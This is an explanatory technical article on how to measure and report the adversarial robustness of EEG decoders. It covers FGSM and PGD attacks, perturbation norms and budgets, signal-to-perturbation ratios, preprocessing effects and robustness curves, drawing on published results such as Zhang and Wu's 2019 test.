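# Measuring the adversarial robustness of EEG decoders: perturbation budgets, metrics and reporting

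## EEG decoders and the first adversarial test

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. An EEG decoder is a trained model that assigns a label to a segment of the recording, such as an imagined movement, a letter the user wants to type, or the presence of a seizure. Decoders are used in brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which turn brain activity into commands for a speller, a wheelchair or a prosthesis, and in clinical software that flags abnormal recordings. Like other trained classifiers, they can fail when their input contains an adversarial perturbation, a small change computed to make them err. A decoder is adversarially robust to the extent that its labels stay correct under such perturbations.

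In *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, Zhang and Wu (2019) ran what was, to their knowledge, the first adversarial test of neural networks for EEG. The results are dramatic and depend a good deal on how the test was set up. Understanding both points requires some background on the signal, the decoders and the attack.

### What EEG records

The EEG signal starts with pyramidal neurons, which make up about two thirds of the neurons in the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer. They are arranged in columns at right angles to its surface, and when many of them receive input at once, their small electric fields add up. Portillo-Lara, Tahirbegi and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the gap*, explain that thousands of neurons must act together before a scalp electrode detects a signal. The skull and scalp weaken the signal, especially above about 30 Hz.

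An EEG measures the voltage between each electrode and a reference electrode, in microvolts (µV, millionths of a volt). *Electroencephalography* (Freedman, 2025) gives typical amplitudes for a normal waking EEG: about 50 µV for alpha waves (8–12 Hz) towards the back of the head, 10 to 20 µV for the faster beta waves at the front, and 20 to 100 µV for theta waves (4–7 Hz). The slow delta waves seen in depressed consciousness or dementia reach 50 to 350 µV. A change of 1 µV is therefore 2% of the amplitude of a typical alpha wave but 5 to 10% of that of a beta wave.

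Much of any EEG recording does not come from the brain. Blinks, muscle movements, the heartbeat and nearby electrical devices all leave traces in it, as Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Interpretable and Robust AI in EEG Systems*. The same stimulus also evokes different responses in different people. For these reasons, the clean accuracy of an EEG decoder (its accuracy on unperturbed test data) is often nearer 70% than 99%.

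### From electrode to label

An amplifier boosts the scalp voltages and a converter turns them into numbers, usually several hundred per second for each channel. Software then filters the recording, for example to the band from 1 to 40 Hz, which removes slow drift and mains hum. It may also change the reference and subtract blinks and muscle activity. Next it cuts the recording into trials, each of which has one true label and is stored as a matrix with a row for each of C channels and a column for each of T time samples. Normalisation rescales the amplitudes, commonly by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. The values are then in standardised units instead of microvolts, and 1 is about one standard deviation of the signal. The decoder takes this matrix and outputs a label.

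These steps strongly affect the resulting decoder. Kessler, Enge and Skeide (2025), in *How EEG preprocessing shapes decoding performance*, took seven public experiments with 40 participants, preprocessed the recordings in 2,592 ways and trained decoders on every version. Filtering out more of the low frequencies consistently raised accuracy. Removing artefacts lowered it, in some cases because the artefacts had helped the decoder. In an experiment on left-hand and right-hand button presses, for example, muscle activity differed between the two hands, which made them easier to tell apart. Two groups that test the same network on the same recordings, but preprocess them differently, may therefore be testing decoders that rely on different parts of the signal, and there is little reason to expect both to fail under the same perturbation.

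### Tasks and decoders

The systematic review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes the typical tasks of EEG-based BCIs. In a P300 task, the decoder detects a rise in the EEG about 300 milliseconds after a rare stimulus, such as the flash of the letter the user is waiting for. A steady-state visual evoked potential (SSVEP) is the brain's response to a light that flickers at a fixed rate, so a decoder can work out which of several flickering targets the user is watching. In motor imagery, the user imagines moving a hand, the feet or the tongue, and the decoder infers which. This is possible because the mu rhythm, a wave in the alpha range over the centre of the head, disappears when a person moves the opposite limb or thinks of doing so, according to StatPearls' *Normal EEG Waveforms* (2025). Outside the typical BCI tasks, seizure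 detection labels a stretch of recording as seizure or no seizure, and emotion recognition assigns it a feeling, as a category or as a position on a scale from unpleasant to pleasant.

The classical decoder for motor imagery is CSP+LDA. Common spatial patterns (CSP) finds weighted sums of the channels whose variance differs as much as possible between two classes. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) then draws a straight boundary between the classes, using those variances as coordinates. Most of the brain activity related to motor imagery lies between 8 and 30 Hz, so the pipeline in *Exploring Feature Selection and Classification Techniques to Improve the Performance* keeps only that range, splits it into narrower bands and computes CSP features in each.

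Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) learn the features and the decision boundary together, directly from the trial matrix. Robustness tests often use three of them. EEGNet, which Lawhern and colleagues proposed in 2016, has only about 1,000 parameters. Schirrmeister and colleagues proposed DeepCNN and ShallowCNN in 2017. DeepCNN has four convolutional blocks and many more parameters than EEGNet, while ShallowCNN has a simpler design modelled on a version of CSP.

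An EEG foundation model is a large encoder pre-trained on many recordings and then adapted to a particular task. BENDR (2021) and BIOT (2023) were early examples. *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) divides the field into encoder-only models, used mainly for classification, and generative models, which link EEG to language. The six models in the benchmark *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) range from BIOT, with 3.19 million parameters, to REVE, with 69.19 million, nearly 70,000 times as many as EEGNet. Their developers have worked mostly on accuracy and transfer between datasets. *SW-ProxyCE* (August 2026), a paper on attacks against such models, describes their robustness to adversarial perturbations as "largely unexplored".

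### What an attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the decoder's architecture and parameters and can compute its gradients. A developer who wants to know the worst case has the same access. In a grey-box attack, as Zhang and Wu use the term, the attacker has the decoder's training data but not its architecture or parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker has none of these and can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Wu and colleagues use "grey-box" more broadly, for any attack with limited information about the decoder, so readers need a list of what the attacker had as well as the label.

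An attacker without access to the decoder's gradients can use a transfer attack, which means training a substitute model, computing the perturbation on it and applying that perturbation to the decoder. This often works because different models trained for the same task tend to fail on the same perturbed inputs. Researchers still disagree about why they do. Some attribute it to similarity between the models, but similarity is mutual, and attacks can transfer from one model to another yet fail in the reverse direction.

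Attacks also differ in their aim. With three classes A, B and C, a targeted attack might try to make the decoder output A for every trial. An untargeted attack on a trial from class A succeeds if the decoder outputs B or C. For a single trial in a two-class task, the two aims are the same because there is only one wrong label.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in 2014 for image classifiers. Applied to an EEG trial, it is one line:

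x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the clean trial, y its true label and θ the parameters of the decoder. The loss J grows as the decoder's output moves away from y. Training adjusts θ to lower J, whereas the attack keeps θ fixed and adjusts x to raise J. The gradient ∇ₓ J has one entry for each channel and time sample, which is the slope of the loss with respect to that amplitude. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, as +1 or −1. The perturbation budget ε sets the size of the step, so every amplitude in the perturbed trial x̃ is exactly ε above or below its clean value, unless its slope is zero.

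Steps this small can do damage because there are so many of them. A P300 trial in the 2019 test has 32 channels and 256 time samples, or 8,192 numbers. Suppose the loss has the same slope magnitude g in each. To a first approximation, an attack that moves every number by ε then raises the loss by 8,192εg, since every step pushes the loss up. If the signs were random, most steps would cancel, and the typical change would be about √8,192 εg, or roughly 90εg. Real gradients are less even, which narrows the gap, and a network is only roughly linear over a short step. Because of this gap, a fair test includes a matched-noise control, which applies random noise of the same size as the attack to the same trials. If the noise did as much harm as the attack, the decoder would be fragile to noise of that size, and computing a gradient would add nothing.

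### The 2019 test

Zhang and Wu used three datasets. In the P300 dataset, eight people watched six images flash in random order, and the decoder had to tell flashes of the target image from the rest. Each person contributed about 3,300 trials. The second dataset had 340 trials from each of 16 people and concerned error-related negativity (ERN), a brain response to feedback that something has gone wrong. The third, a motor imagery dataset from a public competition, had 576 trials from each of nine people and four classes (left hand, right hand, feet and tongue). Zhang and Wu trained EEGNet, DeepCNN and ShallowCNN on each dataset, both within and across subjects. For the within-subject tests, they shuffled one person's trials and held out 20% for testing. For the cross-subject tests, they trained on everyone but one person and tested on that person.

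The attack was untargeted and perturbed each trial after filtering and normalisation, immediately before the network. FGSM needs the true label, which an attacker would not normally have at test time. Zhang and Wu therefore replaced y with y′ = f(x), the label the decoder gives to the clean trial, and called the variant unsupervised FGSM. Their budgets were 0.1 for P300 and ERN and 0.05 for motor imagery, roughly a tenth and a twentieth of the signal's standard deviation. They halved the budget for motor imagery because the networks trained on that dataset were more sensitive to noise, so its results are not directly comparable with those for the other datasets. For the control, they added +ε or −ε at random to every value.

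The table gives EEGNet's raw accuracy, which is the share of trials it classifies correctly. In the grey-box columns, the perturbation comes from a substitute model with the named architecture, trained on the same data as EEGNet.

| Task | Clean | Random noise | White-box | Grey-box, EEGNet | Grey-box, DeepCNN | Grey-box, ShallowCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300, within subject | 0.817 | 0.816 | 0.195 | 0.234 | 0.283 | 0.675 |
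| ERN, within subject | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.235 | 0.428 | 0.538 | 0.699 |
| Motor imagery, within subject | 0.671 | 0.655 | 0.156 | 0.234 | 0.468 | 0.355 |
| P300, across subjects | 0.699 | 0.698 | 0.309 | 0.364 | 0.467 | 0.535 |
| ERN, across subjects | 0.625 | 0.627 | 0.390 | 0.356 | 0.326 | 0.524 |
| Motor imagery, across subjects | 0.450 | 0.446 | 0.237 | 0.253 | 0.283 | 0.279 |

The main finding is that the attack reduced accuracy far more than random noise did. On within-subject P300 trials, random noise lowered EEGNet's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while the attack lowered it by 62. On motor imagery, the losses were about 1.5 and 51 points. DeepCNN and ShallowCNN showed the same pattern. Raw accuracy can overstate a decoder's performance on P300 data, because only one image in six is the target and a decoder that always output "non-target" would score about 0.83. But balanced accuracy,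 the mean of the per-class accuracies, also fell by 57 points, from 0.792 to 0.220.

An accuracy of 0.195 on a two-class task is much worse than guessing because unsupervised FGSM pushes each trial away from the label the decoder gave it, whether or not that label was right. If every push succeeded, every correct trial would become wrong and every wrong trial would become correct, leaving an accuracy of 1 − 0.817 = 0.183. The observed 0.195 is close to that, so the attack probably reversed almost every decision, including the mistaken ones. This is not the worst case for the decoder, since an attack with access to the true labels could leave the mistakes in place and drive the accuracy towards zero.

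The same reasoning applies to the cross-subject rows. Under attack, EEGNet's accuracy on P300 trials was 0.309 for people outside its training set and 0.195 within subject. The higher figure doesn't show greater robustness. Cross-subject accuracy was 0.699 before the attack, so reversing every prediction would have left 1 − 0.699 = 0.301. The decoder failed just as completely across subjects, but it had made more mistakes to begin with, and the attack turned them into correct answers.

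Grey-box attacks mostly did less damage than white-box attacks, and how much they did depended heavily on the substitute model. On within-subject P300 trials, a DeepCNN substitute lowered EEGNet's score to 0.283, but a ShallowCNN substitute lowered it only to 0.675. Zhang and Wu found that the perturbations differed between models, which probably explains the gap. Those computed on EEGNet had most of their energy between 3 and 5 Hz, those computed on DeepCNN were slightly more scattered, and those computed on ShallowCNN were spread almost evenly over all times and frequencies.

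The cross-subject ERN row is an exception to the pattern. Perturbations from a DeepCNN substitute lowered EEGNet's accuracy further (to 0.326) than perturbations from EEGNet itself (to 0.390), even though the white-box attacker knows more. The label replacement may again be responsible. A grey-box attack pushes trials away from the substitute's predicted labels, and DeepCNN was the better decoder here, with a clean accuracy of 0.672. If the attack pushed every trial away from DeepCNN's label, EEGNet's accuracy would be 1 − 0.672 = 0.328, almost exactly the observed value.

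For the black-box setting, Zhang and Wu trained the substitute on the target's responses to recordings from people outside its training set. EEGNet's score on P300 fell from 0.757 to between 0.396 and 0.524, depending on the substitute, while DeepCNN's score on motor imagery fell only from 0.522 to 0.438 at worst. They also ran white-box experiments on averages of ten P300 trials and on a motor imagery decoder that converts the signal into a spectrogram (a map of its energy over time and frequency). The spectrogram did not protect the decoder, whose mean accuracy fell from 0.742 to 0.204.

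This early test used small networks, a single-step gradient attack, offline recordings and no defence. It showed that a perturbation about a tenth the size of the signal can change the classifications made by three standard EEG networks, while random noise of the same size has almost no effect.

It is harder to say how far a figure like 0.195 applies beyond its own experiment, because it depends on choices that another tester could make differently. The perturbation budget was 0.1 in normalised amplitude, and a larger or smaller one would have given a different accuracy. The perturbation was not required to be physiologically plausible, and one that takes only the values +ε and −ε is unlike anything that neurons or muscles produce. The attacker had access to the whole decoder and the complete trial before computing the perturbation. The attack used one gradient step, where other methods use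 many. The metric was accuracy over all trials, which combines correct decisions that the attack spoiled with mistakes that it happened to correct. An attack success rate, counted only over trials that the decoder had classified correctly before the attack, would have separated the two. The paper gave its main results as means over subjects, without indicating how much the decoders differed from person to person.

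## How large a perturbation is: norms, units and signal-to-perturbation ratio

Zhang and Wu used perturbation budgets of 0.1 and 0.05, and other tests of EEG decoders use budgets from 0.001 to 1. These numbers are often not comparable. A perturbation of a trial is a matrix with one change for each channel and time sample. To judge its size, a tester has to reduce thousands of changes to one number and then choose something to compare that number with.

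### What each norm allows

Let δ be the perturbation, δ(c, t) its value at channel c and time sample t, and N = C × T the number of entries. A norm measures the size of the whole matrix, and tests of EEG decoders draw on three:

- maximum norm: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δ(c, t)|
- Euclidean norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δ(c, t)²)
- count norm: ‖δ‖₀ = the number of entries where δ(c, t) is not zero

Under the maximum norm, the attacker may change every amplitude in the trial by up to ε. Zhang and Wu used this norm. FGSM suits it because it changes every entry by +ε or −ε, which is, to a first approximation, the most harmful change within that limit.

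A Euclidean budget of ε limits the square root of the sum of squared changes over the input's N entries. An attacker can use the whole budget by changing one entry by ε or every entry by ε/√N. To a first approximation, the most harmful perturbation is proportional to the gradient of the loss, with the largest changes to the entries that affect the loss most.

A count budget limits how many entries the attacker may change, but not the size of each change. It therefore needs a second limit on size, since otherwise a 1,000 µV spike would count the same as a 1 µV change. Yi, Ming and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Frequency Jointed Imperceptible Adversarial Attack to Brainprint Recognition with Deep Learning Models*, mention a sparse attack called SAGA, which perturbs only certain channels and time segments.

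The gap between the maximum and Euclidean norms grows with the size of the trial. *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy* (Chen, Wang and Wu, 2024) used trials of 22 channels by 1,000 samples from the 2019 test's motor imagery dataset, so each trial has N = 22,000 entries and √N is about 148. If the loss has the same slope g in every entry, a maximum-norm budget of ε can raise the loss by 22,000εg, while a Euclidean budget of ε can raise it by only about 148εg.

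### The ratio in decibels

The signal-to-perturbation ratio compares the perturbation with the signal it sits on:

ratio = 10 log₁₀(signal power / perturbation power)

Power here is the mean of the squared amplitudes. A signal with mean zero and standard deviation σ has power σ². A perturbation of +ε or −ε in every entry has power ε², whatever the pattern of signs. The ratio is therefore 10 log₁₀(σ²/ε²), or

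ratio = 20 log₁₀(σ/ε)

In standardised units σ is about 1, so the signal-to-perturbation ratio is 20 dB at ε = 0.1 and 26 dB at ε = 0.05. Halving the budget adds 6 dB.

The 2019 results agree with the formula. For perturbations computed on EEGNet, Zhang and Wu reported 20.43 dB on P300 and 20.26 dB on ERN, both at ε = 0.1, and 25.50 dB on motor imagery at ε = 0.05. Solving for σ gives about 1.05, 1.03 and 0.94, so the normalised signals had a standard deviation close to 1. The ratios for DeepCNN and ShallowCNN were up to 0.13 dB higher, probably because the loss gradient was zero for a few entries, which FGSM therefore left unchanged. If 2% of the entries stay unchanged, the perturbation loses 2% of its power and the ratio rises by 0.09 dB.

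The signal-to-perturbation ratio measures only the size of a perturbation, not its effect on accuracy. The matched-noise control had the same ratios as the EEGNet attack to two decimal places but barely affected accuracy.

The signal-to-perturbation ratio is also an average over the whole trial. On a trial of 22 channels with σ = 1, the ratio is 20 dB for a change of ±0.1 everywhere, ±1 in 1% of the entries, or ±0.47 in every sample of only one channel. In the one-channel case, the ratio on the affected channel is under 7 dB, and a person looking at that trace would be much more likely to notice the change. Calculating the ratio for each channel would reveal the difference.

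An absolute distance has the opposite problem, because it leaves out the size of the signal. Yi and colleagues attacked networks that identify people from their EEG, and reported both the Euclidean distance and the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed trials. Cosine similarity is 1 when two trials have exactly the same shape. When they ran FGSM against EEGNet, the mean distance was smaller on the SEED dataset (316) than on EEGMMI (382), but the cosine similarity was also lower (0.9883 compared with 0.9986). If the perturbation is uncorrelated with the signal, those similarities correspond to signal-to-perturbation ratios of about 16 dB on SEED and 25 dB on EEGMMI. These are rough conversions from averages, but they suggest that the SEED perturbations were about 9 dB larger relative to the signal.

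### From standardised units to microvolts

Multiplying a budget by the normalisation's divisor converts it into physical units. For the P300 data, Zhang and Wu subtracted the mean, divided by 10 and clipped values beyond ±5, so a budget of 0.1 is a change of 1 in the units of the recording.

Zhang and Wu did not specify those units, but their ratio strongly suggests microvolts. A standard deviation of 1.05 after dividing by 10 corresponds to about 10.5 before division. For EEG filtered to 1–40 Hz, 10.5 µV is ordinary, while 10.5 mV would be hundreds of times too large. The attack therefore very probably changed each amplitude by about 1 µV.

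The other two datasets have no such fixed conversion. Zhang and Wu z-scored the ERN trials, so ε is in units of standard deviation. An ε of 0.1 equals 1 µV if the standard deviation was 10 µV and 2 µV if it was 20 µV. They standardised the motor imagery recordings with a moving average that gives older samples less weight, so the microvolt equivalent of ε = 0.05 changes during the recording.

Normalising each channel separately also makes the budget vary across the scalp. In *SW-ProxyCE*, the attack on EEG foundation models, preprocessing z-scores each channel of each trial separately. If a central channel has a standard deviation of 8 µV in one trial and a frontal channel containing a blink has 40 µV, a budget of 0.1 allows changes of 0.8 µV on the central channel and 4 µV on the frontal one. This may be sensible, since a 4 µV change is easier to hide in a blink. But a single figure in microvolts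 can't describe this budget, so a study that reports it in physical units has to publish the standard deviations used for scaling, or their distribution.

### The same ε, two very different losses

Bindra (2026), in *When Certificates Fail*, attacked EEGNet on the same motor imagery dataset that Zhang and Wu used in 2019. At ε = 0.05, the network lost 5.7 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 51 points in the 2019 study at the same nominal budget.

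Bindra's attack should have been stronger than Zhang and Wu's earlier one. Zhang and Wu took a single gradient step, whereas Bindra used projected gradient descent (PGD) with 40 steps and two restarts. PGD takes many smaller steps and brings the perturbation back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. Either EEGNet had become far more robust, or 0.05 did not represent the same perturbation size in both papers.

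Bindra does not state the norm of the PGD attack, but two details of the same audit suggest that it is Euclidean. The random perturbations that accompany the attack are explicitly Euclidean. Bindra also counts a trial as provably safe only if the decoder's output for the true class exceeds the next highest output by more than about √2·L·ε, where L limits how fast the outputs can change with the input. The factor √2 comes from the Euclidean norm, because if a vector of outputs moves by a Euclidean distance d, the difference between any two of its entries changes by at most √2·d.

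The table gives the lowest signal-to-perturbation ratio, meaning the strongest perturbation, that each norm permits for trials of 22 by 1,000 entries with a standard deviation of 1. The last column gives the accuracy that EEGNet lost, averaged over nine people, from a clean accuracy of 59.4%.

| ε | Ratio if maximum norm | Average change per entry if Euclidean | Ratio if Euclidean | Accuracy lost in Bindra's test (points) |
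|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 26 dB | 0.0003 | 69 dB | 5.7 |
| 0.10 | 20 dB | 0.0007 | 63 dB | 11.0 |
| 0.25 | 12 dB | 0.0017 | 55 dB | 25.7 |
| 0.50 | 6 dB | 0.0034 | 49 dB | 42.3 |
| 1.00 | 0 dB | 0.0067 | 43 dB | 56.4 |

Each ε could be a limit on the maximum norm or on the Euclidean norm, and the two readings differ by 43 dB, or a factor of 22,000 in power. If the norm was the maximum norm, a budget of 1 lets the attacker add a perturbation as strong as the EEG. If it was Euclidean, even the largest budget in the test allows a root-mean-square change of less than 1% of a standard deviation.

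The tests also differed in other ways. Zhang and Wu's shuffled split drew training and test trials from the same sessions, while Bindra trained on one session and tested on the other. Bindra standardised each trial separately instead of using a moving average. Bindra's EEGNet had 2,484 parameters, compared with about 1,000 in Zhang and Wu's 2019 version.

The data split can't explain the gap. Chen and colleagues also trained on one session of this dataset and tested on the other, and their ordinary EEGNet had a clean accuracy of 60.8%, close to Bindra's. A maximum-norm budget of 0.05 standard deviations brought it down to 1.7% under FGSM and 1.1% under PGD. (These figures are lower than the 15.6% of 2019 partly because Chen and colleagues gave the attack the true labels.)

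Their results also allow a rough test of the two readings. Under PGD at a maximum-norm budget of 0.01, Chen and colleagues' network lost 25 points. Bindra's lost about the same at 0.25. If both budgets refer to the maximum norm, it took a perturbation 25 times larger to do the same damage to Bindra's network, which would be remarkable for an undefended EEGNet. If Bindra's budget is Euclidean, Bindra's perturbation was the smaller one, because a change of 0.01 in all 22,000 entries has a Euclidean norm of 1.48, about six times 0.25. Part of that gap is expected, since a Euclidean attack concentrates on the entries that matter most and so does more harm per unit of Euclidean distance. Preprocessing and training could account for some of the rest.

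Bindra's tests with ordinary noise support the same conclusion. EEGNet lost 16 points under Gaussian noise of severity 0.25. If severity means the standard deviation of the noise, a maximum-norm attack at 0.25 could have had the same power, and 40 steps of optimisation would have removed only another 10 points. By contrast, the 2019 attack on motor imagery did more than 30 times as much damage as noise of the same size.

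So the Euclidean reading fits better, although the paper does not specify the norm, and a badly tuned maximum-norm attack could also have produced a small loss. On this evidence, the smaller loss, 5.7 points rather than 51, does not show that EEGNet has become more robust. *AERIAL* (2026), a study of compressed decoders on the same dataset, uses maximum-norm budgets from 0.001 to 0.01 after standardisation. Even the smallest of these, applied to every entry of its slightly longer trials, has a Euclidean norm of 0.16, about three times a Euclidean budget of 0.05.

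### Scaling the budget to the signal

EEG amplitudes vary between people, sessions and amplifiers, so most tests scale the perturbation budget to the signal. One rule is to z-score the trial and then apply a fixed ε. Chen and colleagues instead set the largest change to ε times the standard deviation of the signal. The two rules are equivalent if they use the same standard deviation. If one uses the standard deviation of a single channel in a single trial and the other uses that of a whole dataset, the dataset-wide rule gives quiet trials a larger perturbation relative to their amplitude.

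The standard deviation rule keeps the signal-to-perturbation ratio the same when preprocessing changes the scale. Before training some of their networks, Chen and colleagues align the recordings by multiplying the trials of a session by a matrix chosen so that the average of XXᵀ becomes the identity, where X is a trial. Each channel's squared amplitudes then add up to 1 over a trial, on average. With 1,000 samples per trial, the standard deviation is about 0.032. A fixed ε of 0.05 would be larger than this standard deviation, giving a ratio of −4 dB. An ε set to 5% of the standard deviation would be 0.0016, and the ratio would remain 26 dB.

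Yi and colleagues use a third rule for the gradient attacks against which they compare their own method. They multiply ε by the variance of the trial:

ε′ = ε · σ²

The rule multiplies ε by the trial's variance, which is in microvolts squared if the EEG is in microvolts. The units therefore do not match, and the size of the perturbation depends on the unit in which the data are stored. For ε = 0.01 and a trial with a standard deviation of 10 µV, the rule gives 0.01 × 100 = 1 µV if the data are stored in microvolts. If the same trial is stored in millivolts, the standard deviation is 0.01 and the variance is 0.0001, so the rule gives 0.000001 mV, or 0.001 µV, which is a thousand times smaller.

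Even with the unit fixed, the variance rule makes the perturbation relative to the signal, ε′/σ = εσ, grow with the trial's amplitude. The perturbation is 10% of the standard deviation when σ is 10 µV, and 20%, or 4 µV, when σ is 20 µV. Trials full of blinks and muscle activity therefore get the strongest attack relative to their signal. Yi and colleagues adopted the variance rule because EEG is non-stationary, meaning that its statistics change over time. The standard deviation rule also adapts to these changes, and it keeps the ratio constant. On data with a standard deviation of 1, all three rules give the same budget.

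### Before or after preprocessing

Zhang and Wu, Bindra, *AERIAL* and *SW-ProxyCE* all describe attacks on data that has already been filtered and normalised. This is convenient because the gradient can be computed directly with respect to the decoder's input matrix. But ε then describes a change to that matrix, and producing the same change from the electrode may require a much larger perturbation there, or may be impossible.

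Filtering makes the biggest difference. The P300 recordings were sampled at 2,048 Hz, which can represent frequencies up to 1,024 Hz, and Zhang and Wu kept only 1–40 Hz. A random pattern of +1 and −1 µV added to the unfiltered recording has its power spread evenly over all frequencies, so an ideal filter passes 39/1,024 of it, or 3.8%. This leaves about 0.2 µV RMS and raises the ratio by 14 dB. A smooth 10 Hz wave of 1 µV would pass through almost intact. The same microvolt budget at the electrode can therefore produce quite different budgets at the decoder, depending on the perturbation's frequencies.

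Other steps remove some changes completely. Subtracting the mean removes a constant offset. Re-referencing to the average of all channels, part of the preprocessing in *SW-ProxyCE*, removes anything that is the same on every channel. Standardising each trial undoes a change of overall amplitude. When Bindra halved the amplitude of trials after standardisation, EEGNet lost 30 points of accuracy. Halving it before standardisation would not have affected accuracy, because the divisor would have halved as well. Bindra therefore describes these changes as tests of the model's input, not as simulations of a device.

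P300 spellers commonly average several trials, and Zhang and Wu compared perturbing the trials before averaging with perturbing the average itself. They trained the networks on averages of ten trials, which raised EEGNet's clean accuracy to 0.957. At ε = 0.1, perturbing the ten trials separately before averaging reduced EEGNet's accuracy to 0.246, while perturbing the average directly reduced it to 0.043. For ShallowCNN, the accuracies were 0.547 and 0.132.

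Two effects probably contribute. Perturbations computed separately for ten trials partly cancel when averaged. Averaging also shrinks the background EEG, by a factor of up to √10 if it is unrelated between trials, so a perturbation of ±0.1 added to an average is a larger share of the remaining signal than the same perturbation added to a single trial. The two attacks could have considerably different signal-to-perturbation ratios in decibels despite having the same ε.

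A tester can add the perturbation earlier in the pipeline and still compute gradients, as long as the steps between that point and the decoder are differentiable. For the decoder that works on spectrograms, Zhang and Wu computed the gradient back through the frequency transform and the spatial filters and perturbed the time series that enters them. Band-pass filters and z-scoring are also differentiable, so in principle a test could set the budget in microvolts on the recording and then preprocess the perturbed recording as usual.

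### Curves over budgets

A single budget is an arbitrary point on a scale, even when its norm, unit and injection point are specified. A robustness curve plots accuracy against a range of budgets. In Zhang and Wu's white-box tests, accuracy first fell rapidly as ε grew, then levelled off at a low value. The meaning of a single accuracy measurement therefore depends on whether accuracy was still falling at that budget or had already levelled off.

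Chen and colleagues' undefended networks show both regions. On the four-class motor imagery dataset, PGD with a budget of 0.05 reduced the accuracies of EEGNet, DeepCNN and ShallowCNN to 1.1%, 0.8% and 0.7%, which are too low to distinguish the networks. With a budget of 0.01, the accuracies were 35.9%, 31.3% and 31.6%, which leaves room for a comparison.

Accuracy curves can also cross, so that the better network depends on the perturbation budget. On a dataset of left-hand and right-hand imagery from 60 people, ShallowCNN had a clean accuracy of 73.6% and DeepCNN only 57.3%. Under PGD, DeepCNN was ahead by 48.9% to 44.4% at a budget of 0.01 and by 19.3% to 4.3% at 0.05. A study that reported only the results at 0.05 would leave out DeepCNN's 16.3-point deficit on clean data.

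*SW-ProxyCE* tests maximum-norm budgets of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 on z-scored input, which correspond to signal-to-perturbation ratios of 26, 20 and 14 dB. The attack has no access to the decoders it targets, and computes its perturbations on the public encoder from which those decoders were built. The sweep covers 36 combinations of dataset, encoder, adaptation method and data split. The table gives the mean balanced accuracy in per cent. A linear probe keeps the encoder fixed and trains only a linear classifier on top of it, whereas full fine-tuning also retrains the encoder.

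| Decoders | Clean | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 36 combinations | 60.4 | 44.8 | 37.5 | 32.2 |
| Linear probe | 57.3 | 34.7 | 25.5 | 21.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 63.5 | 54.9 | 49.5 | 42.7 |
| Tested on new people | 53.9 | 42.0 | 35.9 | 30.6 |
| Tested within subject | 66.9 | 47.7 | 39.1 | 33.7 |

Raising ε from 0 to 0.05 lowers mean accuracy by 15.6 points, going on to 0.10 lowers it by another 7.3, and going on to 0.20 lowers it by only 5.4 more. Much of the loss therefore occurs below the smallest budget in the sweep, where the curve has no points. The averages also combine tasks with two, three and four classes. Chance accuracy on this mix is 36%, so the mean of 37.5% at ε = 0.10 is already close to chance. The fully fine-tuned decoders are more robust, and their accuracy is still falling at ε = 0.20.

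Balanced accuracy fell with every increase in the budget in 35 of the 36 combinations. The exception was a linear probe on the encoder CBraMod, tested within subject on motor imagery. Its accuracy fell from 50.2% on clean trials to 25.8% and then 1.4%, but rose to 13.9% at the largest budget. A worst-case curve can't rise, because every perturbation that fits within 0.10 also fits within 0.20. A rising curve is therefore a sign that the attack has missed stronger perturbations within the same budget. This attack took a single full-size step, computed on a different model, so a longer step could overshoot.

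The range of a sweep matters as much as the number of points. *RobustSeiz* (2026), a framework for testing seizure detectors, reports FGSM results for budgets from 0.01 upwards. In one series, labelled "inc", false alarms rose from about 24 per day at 0.01 to 90 at 0.05, 124 at 0.1 and 187 at 0.8. In another, labelled "dec", they rose from 241 per day at 0.01 to 253 at 1.00. The "dec" series begins on the plateau, so the sweep would have to start well below 0.01 to find the budget at which the detector starts to fail.

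## Which perturbations are plausible in a recorded EEG

A perturbation budget limits the size of a perturbation but not its shape. Two perturbations can have the same norm and signal-to-perturbation ratio even if one slightly strengthens the alpha rhythm and the other jumps between +1 µV and −1 µV in a pattern that neither a brain nor an amplifier produces. A decoder that fails on the first has a practical problem, but failure on the second matters only if something could put such a pattern into a recording.

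One test of plausibility, taken from research on image classifiers, is that a person should not be able to see the perturbation. Zhang and Wu adopted a version of it, requiring a perturbation "so small that it is hardly detectable". The test makes sense for images because people decide what the right label is. If a viewer still sees a cat, the label is still "cat" and the classifier is wrong. Most EEG labels do not come from people looking at the signal. In motor imagery, the label is the instruction on the participant's screen, and even an expert would struggle to tell from a second of raw traces which hand the participant imagined moving. Nobody inspects a speller's trials before the decoder acts on them, either. Clinical seizure detection is different, because a neurologist may look at the same recording and disagree with the software.

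### Reference scales

A perturbation budget is more meaningful when it is based on variation already present in EEG recordings, such as amplifier noise, artefacts or natural changes in the signal. These sources lead to very different budgets. The amplitudes given here are rough textbook values, and testers should replace them with measurements from their own equipment and recordings.

A research amplifier typically adds between a few tenths of a microvolt and about 1 µV of noise. This justifies a strict budget, because a decoder that fails within it is reacting to differences smaller than the equipment can measure reliably. If the EEG has a standard deviation of 10 µV, amplifier noise of 0.5 to 1 µV corresponds to 0.05 to 0.1 in standardised units. Zhang and Wu's budgets are about this size, although they did not derive them from amplifier noise. However, amplifier noise is random, and their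 matched-noise control did almost no harm. The similarity in size therefore shows only that a perturbation could be hidden in amplifier noise, and is not evidence that the noise would ever produce it.

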